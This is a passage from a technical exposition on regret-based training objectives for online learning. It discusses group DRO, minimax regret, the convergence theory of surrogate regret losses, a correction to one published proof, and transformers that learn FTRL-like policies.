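If the environments form a short list, the adversary's weights can evolve during training instead of depending on a fixed sharpness. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, uses this approach to train a model that performs well on every group in a dataset. A common algorithm gives all groups equal weight at first and then repeats three steps:

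1. Estimate the current loss Lᵢ of each group i.
2. Multiply the weight pᵢ by exp(sLᵢ), where s is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss Σᵢ pᵢLᵢ.

The second step is Hedge with the sign reversed, because the adversary tries to maximise the loss. The exponent contains the sum of the losses from all earlier iterations, whereas the weights in log-sum-exp depend only on the current losses. A group that stays slightly worse than the others therefore keeps gaining weight until the model improves on it.

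If losses are bounded and s is suitably chosen, the adversary is no-regret. In the convex case, if the model's updates are also no-regret, the average of the models visited approaches the minimax solution. The last model may not approach it, because the model and the adversary can cycle. The method needs one weight per environment, which is practical for dozens of environments but not for 10³⁰ loss sequences.

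Group DRO has a weakness when some groups are noisier than others. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, illustrate it with two data sources. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model has to use one number to predict both, and its loss is the squared error. Only two numbers are available:

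| Prediction | Loss on the constant source | Loss on the coin | Regret on the constant source | Regret on the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Group DRO chooses 0.6 over 0.3 because its largest loss is 0.26 instead of 0.29. This choice lowers the loss on the coin by 0.03 but raises the loss on the constant source by 0.21. Most of the coin's loss is unavoidable, since even the ideal prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Agarwal and Zhang propose *minimax regret optimisation*, which subtracts each source's lowest achievable loss before taking the maximum, so it chooses 0.3. Their algorithm also treats training as a two-player game in which one player follows a no-regret rule and the other plays a best response. It requires only a routine that can train a model on reweighted data.

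Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where subtraction leads to an arguably worse choice. One model has a regret of 0.5 on both of two distributions. Another has 0.5 + ε on the first and zero on the second, for some tiny ε. Because the maximum ignores everything except the worst case, minimax regret selects the first model, although the second is far better overall. Minimising log-sum-exp with k = 20 selects the second model whenever ε is below about 0.035, because log-sum-exp counts both of the first model's regrets. The exponent-weighted average, which equals the maximum when the regrets are tied, selects the second model only if ε is below about 0.00002.

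The lowest achievable loss for a group in a dataset is unknown, unlike the comparator's loss in online learning with a few actions. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) first estimates each group's lowest loss by approximately minimising the loss on that group, then solves the minimax problem with these estimates.

Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, subtract the achievable loss from each group's loss on medical data, where each group consists of patients who had the same tests. A group may have a high loss because its tests reveal little about the outcome. Konti and colleagues note that the subtraction makes no difference when training on an average, because it only shifts the objective by a constant. It matters once the groups' weights depend on which group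 is doing worst.

They estimate each group's achievable loss by nested cross-validation, which selects a model on one part of the data and measures its loss on patients not used to select it. They then lower the estimate by a margin for uncertainty, because an estimate that is too high would understate how much the group's loss could still fall. If all the estimates are wrong by the same amount, the solution does not change.

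Across several datasets and comparisons, their framework reduced worst-group loss by up to 79% and excess loss, the gap between a group's loss and its estimated optimum, by up to 95%. The framework also changes how groups share what the model learns, so these figures do not isolate the effect of subtracting the estimated optimum.

### Smoothing the policy's choice

Some regret losses use a softmax to smooth a discrete choice rather than to approximate the worst-case regret. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) train a router that sends each query to one of several language models. A model's utility is its answer quality minus a penalty for cost, and regret is the gap in utility between the best model for the query and the chosen one. Since the router picks the model with the highest score, a small change in its parameters usually leaves the choice and the regret unchanged.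 They replace the choice with softmax probabilities over the models, which makes regret differentiable, and then minimise its plain average over queries, without giving extra weight to queries with high regret.

*Learning with Combinatorial Optimization Layers* (Dalle, Baty and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to solvers that find routes or schedules. Adding random perturbations or a regularising penalty turns a solver's single plan into a probability distribution over plans, which changes smoothly with the inputs.

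Park and colleagues' networks already output probabilities, so they need smoothing only over loss sequences. Mandi and colleagues' planning models need two kinds of smoothing. SPO+ handles the jumps between plans, and the entropy term handles the jumps that occur when different cases become the worst.

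## When the surrogate approaches the true worst case

Park and colleagues justify the regret-loss by its limit. Under mild conditions, L(θ, k, N) approaches h(W(θ)) as the sample count N and the sharpness k both grow, where W(θ) is the network's worst-case regret. Getting close to this limit can take an impossibly large number of sampled sequences.

### The conditions

Park and colleagues need six conditions for this limit.

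| Condition | What it ensures |
|---|---|
| h and f(·, k) are continuous and non-decreasing | The weighted average cannot exceed h(W(θ)), and no sequence outweighs a worse one |
| If R₁ > R₂, the ratio f(R₁, k)/f(R₂, k) grows without limit as k grows | Smaller regrets lose their share of the weight |
| log f is supermodular | The weighted average never falls as k rises |
| The loss distribution gives every region of the allowed set a positive probability | Some samples eventually come close to the worst sequence |
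| Regret is continuous in the losses and in θ | Sequences close to the worst one have nearly the worst regret |
| The set of allowed parameters is closed and bounded | The same N and k work for every network at once |

*Supermodular* here means that if R₁ > R₂, the ratio f(R₁, k)/f(R₂, k) never falls as k rises. The ratio is exp(k(R₁ − R₂)) for exponential weights and (R₁/R₂)ᵏ for power weights on positive regrets, so both meet this condition. Raising k therefore moves weight from smaller regrets to larger ones, which cannot lower the average.

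Exponential weights with h(x) = x plus a constant meet every requirement on f and h. Squared regret fails because lowering a regret from −1 to −2 raises its square. Park and colleagues use squared regret for their exact results with N = 1, which do not rely on this limit. The weights in their experiments, max(R, 0)ᵏ, also violate a condition, since their ratio for two negative regrets is 0/0. This violation does not affect the limit, because worst-case regret is always positive and a large group almost certainly contains a positive regret.

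The proof relies on few other properties of regret, so Park and colleagues extend it to *dynamic regret*, where the comparator may switch actions every round.

### Why the limit holds

For a fixed network and a small tolerance ε, a sequence is *near-worst* if its h(regret) is above (1 − ε/2) h(W(θ)), and *easy* if its h(regret) is below (1 − ε) h(W(θ)). Regret is continuous, so every sequence in some small region around the worst one is near-worst. The loss distribution gives that region a positive probability, so the probability p that a random sequence is near-worst is also positive.

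The chance that N independent draws all miss the near-worst sequences is (1 − p)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. The largest sampled regret therefore tends to W(θ), which proves the limit when k goes to infinity first.

When k is finite, easy sequences still have some weight and may greatly outnumber the near-worst ones. In a large group there are at most about 1/p easy sequences for every near-worst one. Each easy sequence has at most A(k) times the weight of a near-worst one, where A(k) is the ratio of f at the two thresholds. Together, the easy sequences therefore have at most about A(k)/p times the total weight of the near-worst ones. Since p does not depend on k and A(k) goes to zero as k grows, nearly all the weight ends up on sequences that are not easy. The average is then at least about (1 − ε) h(W(θ)), where ε can be as small as we like.

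This argument treats one network at a time, but training compares many. Let p(ε) be the smallest value of p over all allowed parameters. It is positive because p varies continuously with θ over a closed and bounded set. Replacing p with p(ε) gives a bound for every network:

h(W(θ)) − L(θ, k, N) ≤ h(W(θ)) · [1 − (1 − δ)(1 − ε) / (1 + A(k)(1/p(ε) + O(1/√N)))],

where δ is a small probability that the sample is unrepresentative. A(k) also depends on θ, through W(θ), which Park and colleagues pass over. With exponential weights this is harmless, because W(θ) is never below the minimax regret and A(k) therefore shrinks at a guaranteed rate.

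The surrogate is useful for training because it converges for all networks at once. Suppose L(θ, k, N) is below h(W(θ)) by at most e for every θ. Then, as with log-sum-exp, the network that minimises the surrogate has a value of h(W(θ)) within e of the lowest in the class, although its parameters may be quite different from those of the best network.

The bound gives no useful rate in N. Its O(1/√N) term comes from estimating p(ε), the fraction of near-worst sequences, to within about 1/√N, and the estimate is informative only if 1/√N is much smaller than p(ε). The term's constant therefore grows with 1/p(ε), and Park and colleagues do not estimate p(ε) for any network.

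### The smoothing error

With h(x) = x, the gap between the surrogate and the true worst case splits into two parts:

W(θ) − L(θ, k, N) = [W(θ) − E maxⱼ Rⱼ] + E[maxⱼ Rⱼ − S].

Here S is the weighted average within a group. The first bracket is the *sampling error*, which arises because a group may not contain a near-worst sequence. The second is the *smoothing error*, which arises because the average gives some weight to smaller regrets.

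For exponential weights, the smoothing error is at most (log N)/k, because the average lies between log-mean-exp and the maximum. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves the same inequality for averages over an agent's possible actions. With N = 1,000 and k = 20, the bound is 0.35. This is somewhat loose, because the smoothing error for 1,000 regrets is always at most 4.4/k, or 0.22.

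Power weights have a relative bound instead. If the largest regret in a group is positive and the weights are max(R, 0)ᵏ, the weighted average is at least N to the power −1/k times that regret. For N = 4 and k = 2, the largest setting in Park and colleagues' experiments, this guarantees only half the sampled maximum when h(x) = x.

No weighting rule removes the trade-off between accuracy and smoothness, but the best rule depends on how the two are measured. Epasto (2020), in *Optimal Approximation*, studies how accurately a rule can approximate a maximum for a given sensitivity to changes in its inputs. Exponential weights are optimal if accuracy means the expected shortfall from the maximum and sensitivity is defined by Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A piecewise linear rule is optimal for the worst-case shortfall under another measure of sensitivity,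 and a power rule is optimal for relative shortfall. A different f may therefore suit a particular problem better.

Raising k during training can reduce the smoothing error. Pan and colleagues do this in reinforcement learning, where a fixed k can make the calculation unstable. They prove that value iteration, which repeatedly updates an agent's estimates of future reward, converges to the right answer if k grows without limit. In a small maze, letting k grow as the square or cube of the iteration number left less error than any fixed k they tried. When the agent has to learn from noisy experience, they warn against raising k too fast, because the updates then rely on the highest early estimates, which may be wrong.

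### The sampling error in a 50-round game

Raising k cannot reduce the sampling error, which depends on how rare the bad sequences are. We can calculate this error exactly for follow-the-leader in a game with 50 rounds and two actions. In each round, one action loses 1 and the other loses 0. The learner plays each action with probability 1/2 when their total losses so far are equal.

Follow-the-leader's regret grows only in rounds that start with a tie, by 1/2 each time, because in any other round the learner and the leading action lose the same amount. At most 25 rounds can start with a tie, so the worst-case regret is 12.5. Regret reaches this maximum only if each of the first 24 pairs of rounds contains one loss on each action. Under fair coin flips, the probability of this is 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million.

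The average regret is only 2.8. The table gives the expected largest regret in a group of N random sequences, which is the surrogate's value with h(x) = x and infinite k.

| N | Expected largest regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4.8 |
| 64 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 |
| All sequences | 12.5 |

The largest regret among a thousand samples is typically 9 or 9.5, about a quarter below the true worst case of 12.5. An even chance of drawing a sequence that reaches 12.5 requires 11.6 million samples.

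The required sharpness is much more modest. If N is infinite and a fraction p of sequences have regret within ε of the worst, the exponent-weighted average is at least

W(θ) − ε − (1/k) log(1/p).

This follows because the average is never below log-mean-exp, and the near-worst sequences alone make log-mean-exp at least this large. For the sequences that attain the maximum in the example, ε is zero and log(1/p) is 16.6. The average is 9.7 with k = 2 and, to one decimal place, 12.5 with k = 20. As bad sequences get rarer, the required k grows only in proportion to log(1/p), but the required N grows in proportion to 1/p, because the programmer needs about log(1/δ)/p samples to find a near-worst sequence with probability 1 − δ.

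The sampling distribution also matters. Suppose each loss after the first falls with probability 0.9 on the action that did not lose in the previous round. Every sequence still has a positive probability, so the limit is the same, but about 1 sequence in 13 now produces follow-the-leader's worst case. A distribution that often produces one policy's worst case may rarely produce another's, and the network's policy changes throughout training.

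Training can still give a good result when the sampling error is large for some networks. In this game, the minimax policy has a regret of 2.8 on every sequence, so its sampling error is zero. Follow-the-leader scores 4.8 even with N = 4, so the surrogate ranks the two policies correctly. Under fair coin flips, every policy has an average regret of 2.8, and with N = 2 or more, any policy whose regret varies between sequences has a higher expected maximum. The minimax policy is therefore the exact minimiser of the surrogate.

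The surrogate is much less informative about rare failures. For example, a policy could match the minimax policy except after one particular 25-round history in which action 1 has lost 13 times, when it plays action 1 for the rest of the game. If action 1 then loses every remaining round, the policy's regret is about 26. The history has probability 2⁻²⁵, so with N = 1,000 the change raises the expected largest regret by less than 0.001. Training would therefore do almost nothing to remove this fault, and a random test would almost never reveal it.

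### How fast random search finds a maximum

With continuous losses, the adversary chooses a separate loss for every action in every round, so a game with 20 rounds and 3 actions has 60 losses to choose. If the programmer draws each loss uniformly, the chance that all 60 fall within 10% of the range from their values at a given corner is 10⁻⁶⁰. The network may also have nearly its worst regret on many other sequences, so p(ε) can be much larger than this, though Park and colleagues' conditions do not guarantee that it is.

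General results on random search require some limit on how fast the function can change. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, consider a function whose value changes by at most K times the distance between two points, where K is its *Lipschitz constant*. If this is the only assumption and K can be arbitrarily large, any search method can miss the maximum by an arbitrarily large amount after any finite number of evaluations. For a known K and a search space with m dimensions and diameter Δ, uniform random search with n points comes within

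K Δ (log(1/δ)/n)^(1/m)

of the maximum with probability at least 1 − δ.

In 60 dimensions, this bound falls very slowly as the number of samples grows. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 9% below KΔ, the largest possible difference, with a thousand samples and 19% below it with a million. Halving the bound takes 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) times as many samples.

A cleverer search does not improve the worst-case rate. Malherbe and Vayatis show that any method that only evaluates points has an expected error of at least order n^(−1/m) on some function with the given Lipschitz constant K. The functions in their proof are nearly flat except for one narrow spike, much like the policy with one faulty history. They consider such functions of little practical interest, and their own algorithm, LIPO, does better on functions that fall away steadily from a single maximum. It skips any point where K and the values seen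 so far rule out a new maximum. Even then, their faster rate contains a term of order (2√m)ᵐ, which exceeds 10⁷¹ when m is 60. They also require a single maximum, which excludes the ties that regret training tends to produce.

The advantage of skipping points fades as the dimension grows. Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (*LIPO+*, 2024) prove that LIPO's behaviour quickly approaches that of pure random search, and they checked the proof in the formal language Lean. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) removes the need to know K in advance, but its guarantee still has the exponent 1/m.

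Random samples do support a weaker claim, about the *probability* of a worse case instead of its size. In any dimension, if a fixed network is tested on N independent random sequences, the chance that the next random sequence has higher regret than all of them is at most 1/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 sequences is equally likely to be the worst.

The same idea applies when a programmer chooses the policy by minimising the largest regret over N samples, which is called *scenario optimisation*. If the problem is convex with D parameters, a standard result shows that the expected chance of a new sequence exceeding the largest sampled regret is at most (D + 1)/(N + 1). A neural network's regret is not convex in its parameters, so the result does not cover regret training. Even if it did, it would not rule out rare sequences with much higher regret. In the 50-round example with a thousand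 samples, the chance that a new sequence exceeds the sampled maximum is at most 0.1% on average, but the highest possible regret is a third above the typical sampled maximum.

### Training on a finite number of groups

The surrogate L is an expectation, but a program can only average over finitely many groups. Let M be the number of groups in the training data, each with N sequences, and let D be the number of network parameters. Let θ̂ be the network that minimises the average over these M groups. In their Theorem E.1, Park and colleagues bound how far θ̂ is from minimising the true expectation. For any N and sufficiently large k, with probability at least 1 − ε,

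L(θ̂, k, N) − minimum of L(θ, k, N) ≤ Õ(√((D + log(1/ε))/M)),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms, and ε is now a probability of failure. The argument has three steps:

1. Choose a finite grid of networks such that every allowed θ is within a distance r of one of them. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about D log(1 + 2ρ/r), where ρ is the diameter of the parameter set.
2. For each grid point, bound the difference between the average over M groups and the true expectation. The larger the grid, the larger the error at the worst grid point, but it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the grid's size.
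3. Bound how much the loss can change between a network and its nearest grid point. If the loss has Lipschitz constant C in θ, this is at most Cr.

The third step requires the network's output to be Lipschitz in its parameters. Transformers with bounded parameters and inputs satisfy this, although the constant in Park and colleagues' bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. A smaller r compensates for a larger C, and the final bound depends on r only through the logarithm of 1/r, so the exponential growth adds at most a term proportional to depth. The step from outputs to regret is simple, because two networks facing the same losses have the same comparator, and its loss cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other.

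The hidden constants matter in practice because the error at each grid point is proportional to the range of the loss, which for regret can grow in proportion to T. To bring the error below √T, the scale of the minimax regret, M has to exceed roughly DT. For a network with 100,000 parameters and 100 rounds, that is 10 million groups, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimiser of a non-convex loss.

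Theorem 5.1 combines this bound with the convergence of the surrogate. It states that with high probability,

h(lim over N, lim over k, of W(θ̂)) ≤ h(minimum of W(θ)) + Õ(√(D/M)).

The inner limit sends k to infinity with N fixed, and the outer limit then sends N to infinity. For a single fixed network, L has the same limit in either order. The order matters here because Theorem E.1 requires k to be large enough, and how large may depend on N. Taking k to infinity first satisfies this requirement for each N. If N went to infinity first, a fixed k might stop being large enough.

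Park and colleagues conclude that if the network class contains a no-regret policy and M is large, the trained network is also no-regret. But the theorem describes the limit of infinitely many sequences per group, and gives no guarantee about W(θ̂) for finite N and k.

The term √(D/M) is not needed in that limit, because one group would be enough. As N grows, the sequences in a single group come close to every allowed sequence. Since regret is continuous on a closed and bounded set, the group's largest regret approaches W(θ) for all networks at once. When N is small, M does matter, but the theorem leaves open the larger problem of the gap between the surrogate and the worst case.

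### An error in the Lipschitz constant

The proof of Theorem E.1 contains a mistake in Claim 5. Park and colleagues assert there that, for bounded regrets and large enough k, the weighted average has Lipschitz constant 2 whatever the group size, meaning that it changes by at most twice the largest change in any regret. With exponential weights, this is false for large groups, however large k is.

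For a counterexample, let one regret be the largest and let n others be lower by (log n)/k. Each of the others has 1/n of the top regret's weight, so together they have the same weight as the top one, and the average S is halfway between the two levels. Using the gradient coefficients wⱼ[1 + k(Rⱼ − S)], the top regret has coefficient

½[1 + (log n)/2],

and the others have a combined coefficient of

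½[1 − (log n)/2].

If log n is above 2, the combined coefficient is negative. Raising the top regret and lowering all the others by the same small amount then changes S by (log n)/2 times that amount. This factor exceeds 2 once n is at least 55. With a slightly wider gap of 4/k, the claim fails with only 19 lower regrets.

With k = 1 and n = 1,000, for example, the top regret could be 10 and the others 3.09, which gives an average of S = 6.55. Raising the top regret by 0.1 and lowering the others by 0.1 increases S by 0.35, to 6.90, even though no regret changes by more than 0.1. A larger k does not help, because the same problem occurs with a proportionally smaller gap between the top regret and the others. Power weights fail in the same way when k is large, since they behave like exponential weights over a narrow range of positive regrets.

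Park and colleagues start their proof from the fact that the maximum has Lipschitz constant 1. They then use Berge's maximum theorem, which describes how the solution of an optimisation problem varies with a parameter, to argue that the constant must be close to 1 when k is large. The theorem requires the function being maximised to be continuous, but the function is not continuous at infinite k. For any fixed pair of regret lists, the ratio of changes settles at 1 or below as k grows. However, the pair with the largest ratio has a gap that shrinks like 1/k, so there is always a worse pair. The published version (Park and colleagues, 2025) contains the same claim and proof.

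The mistake costs little, because a bound that grows slowly with N can replace the constant 2. For exponential weights, k(Rⱼ − S) equals log wⱼ + H(w), where H(w) is the entropy of the weights. The absolute values of the coefficients therefore sum to at most

1 + Σⱼ wⱼ|log wⱼ| + H(w) = 1 + 2H(w) ≤ 1 + 2 log N.

This holds for every k. The Lipschitz constant enters the generalisation bound only through a logarithm, so replacing 2 with 1 + 2 log N barely changes the bound. Even with a million sequences per group, the replacement adds only 2.7 to the logarithm. The number of groups alone already contributes about 7 if M is also a million.

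That repair leaves a slight dependence on N, which would be a problem as N goes to infinity. Comparing the surrogate with the sampled maximum removes this dependence. The maximum has Lipschitz constant 1 for every N, so the grid argument applies to it directly. Replacing the maximum with the exponentially weighted average changes the loss by at most (log N)/k times the Lipschitz constant of h. For fixed N, this bound goes to zero as k grows, so both theorems still hold for exponential weights when the limits are taken in Park and colleagues' order. Pan and colleagues use the same comparison to prove that value iteration converges, even though their average can also amplify changes at finite k.

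The repair extends to any strictly positive f that meets the conditions. Supermodularity makes the average increase monotonically with k towards h of the largest sampled regret. By Dini's theorem, this convergence is uniform on a closed and bounded set because the limit is continuous. Log-mean-exp needs no repair, because Asadi and Littman proved that its Lipschitz constant is 1 for every k and N.

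## What networks trained on regret-loss learn

The convergence theorem for the regret-loss covers the limit of large N and k, but the exact results about trained networks are for N = 1 with squared regret, where the loss is a plain average over random sequences. Networks trained on this loss still come close to FTRL, which has a worst-case guarantee, because of how regret behaves on random losses and because the networks have a restricted form.

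### Why squaring the regret works

Suppose that losses in different rounds are independent and that every action has an expected loss of zero. The learner chooses πₜ before seeing ℓₜ, so its expected loss in round t is zero whatever it chooses. The comparator's total does not depend on the policy either. Every policy therefore has the same expected regret:

E[R] = −E[minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a)].

Park and Ozdaglar prove this for FTRL with normally distributed losses and any step size, and the argument applies to any policy. With three actions and 20 rounds of standard normal losses, the expected regret is 3.78 for FTRL, follow-the-leader and a policy that ignores the losses. The expected regret is unchanged if all actions share a nonzero expected loss, because this shifts the learner's and the comparator's totals equally.

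Minimising average regret on such losses gives no training signal. Squaring the regret does, because

E[R²] = (E[R])² + Var(R).

The first term is the same for every policy, so training minimises the variance of regret, which it can do only by moving regret between sequences. *A Differential Equations Approach to Optimizing Regret Trade-offs* (2013) proves a related result for a gambler who can bet any amount on each bit of a binary sequence. The gambler can achieve a payoff that depends only on the final count if and only if that payoff averages zero over fair coin flips.

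The variance is zero only if a policy has the same regret on every sequence. In the two-action game with binary losses, the minimax policy has this property for any number of rounds. Banerjee, Bhatt and Yu (2024), in *The SMART Approach to Instance-Optimal Online Learning*, call this policy an equaliser. The policy therefore minimises mean squared regret under fair coin flips, as well as worst-case regret.

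In the three-round game, as shown earlier, a network that can set q and r freely reaches the minimax policy this way. If it can only choose the η of FTRL, the two objectives differ slightly:

| Policy | Mean squared regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | 0.7500 | 1.5 |
| Follow-the-leader | 0.6250 | 1 |
| FTRL, η = 1.263 (lowest mean square) | 0.5661 | 0.795 |
| FTRL, η = 1.295 (lowest maximum) | 0.5662 | 0.785 |
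| Minimax policy | 0.5625 | 0.75 |

No FTRL policy has equal regret on all eight strings, so the policy with the lowest mean squared regret trades higher regret on some strings for lower regret on others. This raises the worst-case regret by only 0.01.

### Where the argument stops

The argument holds only if the learner cannot predict the losses. When one action is usually better, as in the earlier example of a 90% coin, squared regret with N = 1 selects follow-the-leader.

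It also requires a policy with equal regret on every sequence, and no such policy exists when losses can be fractional. Every policy has zero regret on a sequence where both actions lose the same amount in every round, but because the minimax regret is positive, every policy also has positive regret on some other sequence. The policy with the smallest variance then depends on how often each kind of sequence occurs in training.

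The argument extends to more than two actions if the training losses come from the right distribution. Gravin and colleagues proved that the optimal adversary can always give every action the same expected loss in the next round. Against such an adversary, all policies have the same expected regret, which is the minimax regret V. The minimax policy never has regret above V, so its regret is exactly V on every sequence the adversary might produce, with zero variance. But another policy could match it on those sequences and have higher regret on others. With four or more actions, this adversary may also have no simple description that could be used to generate training data.

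Even when the minimax policy exactly minimises the average loss, rare faults barely change that average. The fault in the 50-round policy described earlier raises worst-case regret from 2.8 to about 26, but it raises mean squared regret by at most 25/2²⁵, less than one millionth.

Equal regret on every sequence is not always desirable. Banerjee and colleagues point out that if a biased coin decides the losses, follow-the-leader's regret stays bounded as the number of rounds T grows, while the minimax policy's regret grows like √T. Their algorithm, SMART, starts with follow-the-leader and switches at most once to a policy with a worst-case guarantee. Its regret on any sequence is at most 1.58 times the smaller of follow-the-leader's regret and the second policy's guarantee, plus 1. They proved that no algorithm can reduce the factor below 1.43 in the binary game. Training that minimises the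 variance of regret gives up follow-the-leader's low regret on easy sequences like the coin's.

### Linear attention and gradient descent

Park and colleagues found the exact minimiser of mean squared regret for a very small transformer component, a single layer of linear attention. An attention layer turns each past item into a vector, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. Ordinary attention passes the weights through a softmax so that they sum to 1, and linear attention leaves out this step. After t rounds the output is

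Σᵢ (Vℓᵢ + v) · (Kℓᵢ + b)ᵀu,

where the sum runs over past rounds and training sets the matrices V and K and the vectors v, b and u.

Their Theorem 5.2 makes these assumptions:

- N = 1 and h(x) = x².
- The loss vectors are independent draws from one distribution that is symmetric about zero and varies in every direction.
- A decision is any point in a ball of radius ρ around the origin, instead of a list of probabilities. The comparator is the best fixed point in the ball.
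- The output is unrestricted during training. Only afterwards does a projection move any point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it.

Write sₜ for the sum of the first t loss vectors. The theorem states that at every global minimum, the output is a fixed matrix times sₜ. If the coordinates of the losses are independent and have the same distribution, the matrix is a negative multiple of the identity, and the decision is

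πₜ₊₁ = −c sₜ.

This is gradient descent from the origin with step size c. After projection, it is FTRL with a penalty on the squared length of the decision. Park and colleagues state the equivalence for any diagonal covariance matrix. But if the variances differ, each coordinate can have its own step size, which corresponds to a weighted penalty.

The proof first eliminates the constant terms and the terms quadratic in the losses, which the layer can also produce. Because the loss distribution is symmetric, these terms do not help to match the comparator and only add to the mean square, so they are zero at the minimum. The objective is then a quadratic function of the matrix, with a single minimum. When there are many coordinates, each with unit variance, c is of order ρ/√(Td), the usual choice in online learning.

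Training on an average leads to a worst-case guarantee here, and a short calculation shows why. The comparator's total loss is −ρ|s_T|. Adding up the learner's losses gives

R = ρ|s_T| − (c/2)|s_T|² + (c/2) Σₜ |ℓₜ|².

This holds for every loss sequence. The first two terms together are at most ρ²/(2c). If no loss vector is longer than G, it follows that

R ≤ ρ²/(2c) + cG²T/2.

The best choice, c = ρ/(G√T), gives a bound of ρG√T. With two coordinates and standard normal losses, training gives c = 0.63ρ/√T. The loss vectors in training have a root-mean-square length of √2. For loss vectors no longer than that, the best choice is c = 0.71ρ/√T, and the trained value gives a bound only 1% higher.

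Training did not need to be this accurate. A step size ten times too large would make the bound about five times higher, but it would still grow like √T. The guarantee comes from the formula πₜ₊₁ = −c sₜ, and the regret-loss only provides a sensible value of c.

For ordinary softmax attention, Park and colleagues show only that a similar setting is a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero, and not that it is a minimum. Softmax attention averages past losses instead of adding them, so the effective step size falls as 1/t during the game. In ten training runs with 30 rounds and 32 coordinates, the learned matrices approached the predicted form for both kinds of attention.

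### Experiments with small transformers

Park and colleagues also trained a single-layer model and a four-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 512 sequences. Training took 2,000 epochs, or 9,000 for losses that follow a trend.

| Test | Result for the trained networks |
|---|---|
| Random losses | Regret comparable to FTRL and GPT-4 |
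| Linear trend | Both networks had lower regret than FTRL and GPT-4 |
| Sine-wave trend | The four-layer network beat FTRL and was comparable to GPT-4 |
| Noisy alternating losses | Comparable to FTRL, better than GPT-4 |
| Adaptive losses | Comparable to FTRL, better than GPT-4 |
| Repeated games with 2, 3 or 4 players | Similar to FTRL, worse than GPT-4 |

For the trend tests, Park and colleagues trained the networks on linear and sine-wave trends, but not on the test sequences themselves. Beating FTRL on these tests shows that the networks learned to predict a familiar pattern. It is little evidence about their worst case, since FTRL is designed without any assumption about trends.

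In the repeated games, every payoff was a random number between 0 and 10. Park and colleagues suggest two reasons for GPT-4's advantage. The trained networks resemble FTRL, and a better policy than FTRL may exist when the other players are also learning, because such players are less hostile than an adversary. Training may also have stopped before the loss reached its minimum.

The researchers used two statistical tests to judge whether regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. One checks whether regret per round falls in more than half of the rounds. The other fits a power law to regret over time and checks whether the exponent is below 1. Follow-the-leader should pass both tests on random losses where one action is clearly better, because its regret stays bounded, so passing them on such losses does not show that a policy is no-regret.

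The adaptive test is harder. In each round, the action to which the learner gives more probability loses 10 and the other loses nothing. Follow-the-leader fails badly here. However, this is the greedy rule that missed the worst case in the three-round game, and in longer games it can miss by more. Consider FTRL over 100 rounds with losses of 0 or 1 and η = 0.235, the value that minimises its standard bound:

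- Against the adaptive rule, the losses keep returning to a tie, and FTRL's regret is 2.9.
- If the losses alternate for 84 rounds and then fall on one action for the last 16, its regret is 5.6.

A network with FTRL's regret on the adaptive test could thus have nearly twice that regret on a simple sequence outside the test.

### The ablation of N and k

Park and colleagues compared N = 1, 2 and 4 and k = 1 and 2 by plotting regret for two actions with independent random losses, either uniform between 0 and 10 or normal with mean 5 and variance 1. They drew no conclusion about which setting is best.

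These tests could not have settled the question, because both actions have the same expected loss in every round and so every policy has the same expected regret. A network trained with N = 4 and one that always plays 1/2 would differ only in how much their regrets vary from sequence to sequence, and any gap between their average regrets would be sampling noise. A more informative test would compare the upper tails of their regret, or use losses chosen to make each network do badly.

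### Training with probabilities

The training loss in Theorem 5.2 ignores the final projection, which is a limitation because most online learning problems need a probability for each action. Park and colleagues conjectured that a softmax output would lead to FTRL with an entropy penalty, but could not complete the proof. Park and Ozdaglar completed it in July 2026.

Their model applies a softmax to the output of linear attention and includes the softmax in training. The losses are independent standard normal draws, and the objective is again mean squared regret. Theorem 1 states that the following policy is a stationary point for some η of order 1/√T, up to factors that depend on the number of actions and logarithms:

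πₜ₊₁ = softmax(−η sₜ).

This is the entropy version of FTRL, which game theorists call smoothed fictitious play. To prove the theorem, Park and Ozdaglar check each group of parameters:

1. A bias that adds the same amount to every action's score has no effect, because the softmax ignores it.
2. Another parameter would let the network give past rounds different weights depending on their losses. By symmetry, its first-order effect averages to zero.
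3. The remaining matrix multiplies the losses. Since all actions are alike in training, the whole gradient in this matrix vanishes if the derivative with respect to η does.

That leaves only η to find. At η = 0 the learner ignores the losses, and its regret is high whenever one action happens to do well. A small η shifts the learner slightly towards that action, which reduces the variance. If η is too large, the learner's total loss fluctuates more and the variance rises again. The derivative is therefore zero somewhere in between.

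Park and Ozdaglar also prove that this η can be chosen as a local minimum among policies of the form softmax(−η sₜ). They do not prove that it is a local minimum among all parameter settings, so changing some other parameter might still lower the loss. They also do not prove that gradient descent reaches it.

They tested the second question by training the one-layer model from random starting values in three separate runs, each with three actions and 20 rounds. For each trained network, they then found the η that made FTRL match it best on 4,096 new sequences. This η averaged 0.446, and on average only 2.71% of the network's probability would have to move to different actions to match FTRL exactly.

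The learned η is reasonable by classical standards. For losses between 0 and 1, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives η = √(8 ln d / T) for this policy. Such losses have a standard deviation of at most 1/2. The training losses have twice that standard deviation, so η should be half as large, which gives 0.33 with three actions and 20 rounds. The learned value is about a third higher, which raises the standard regret bound by only 4%.

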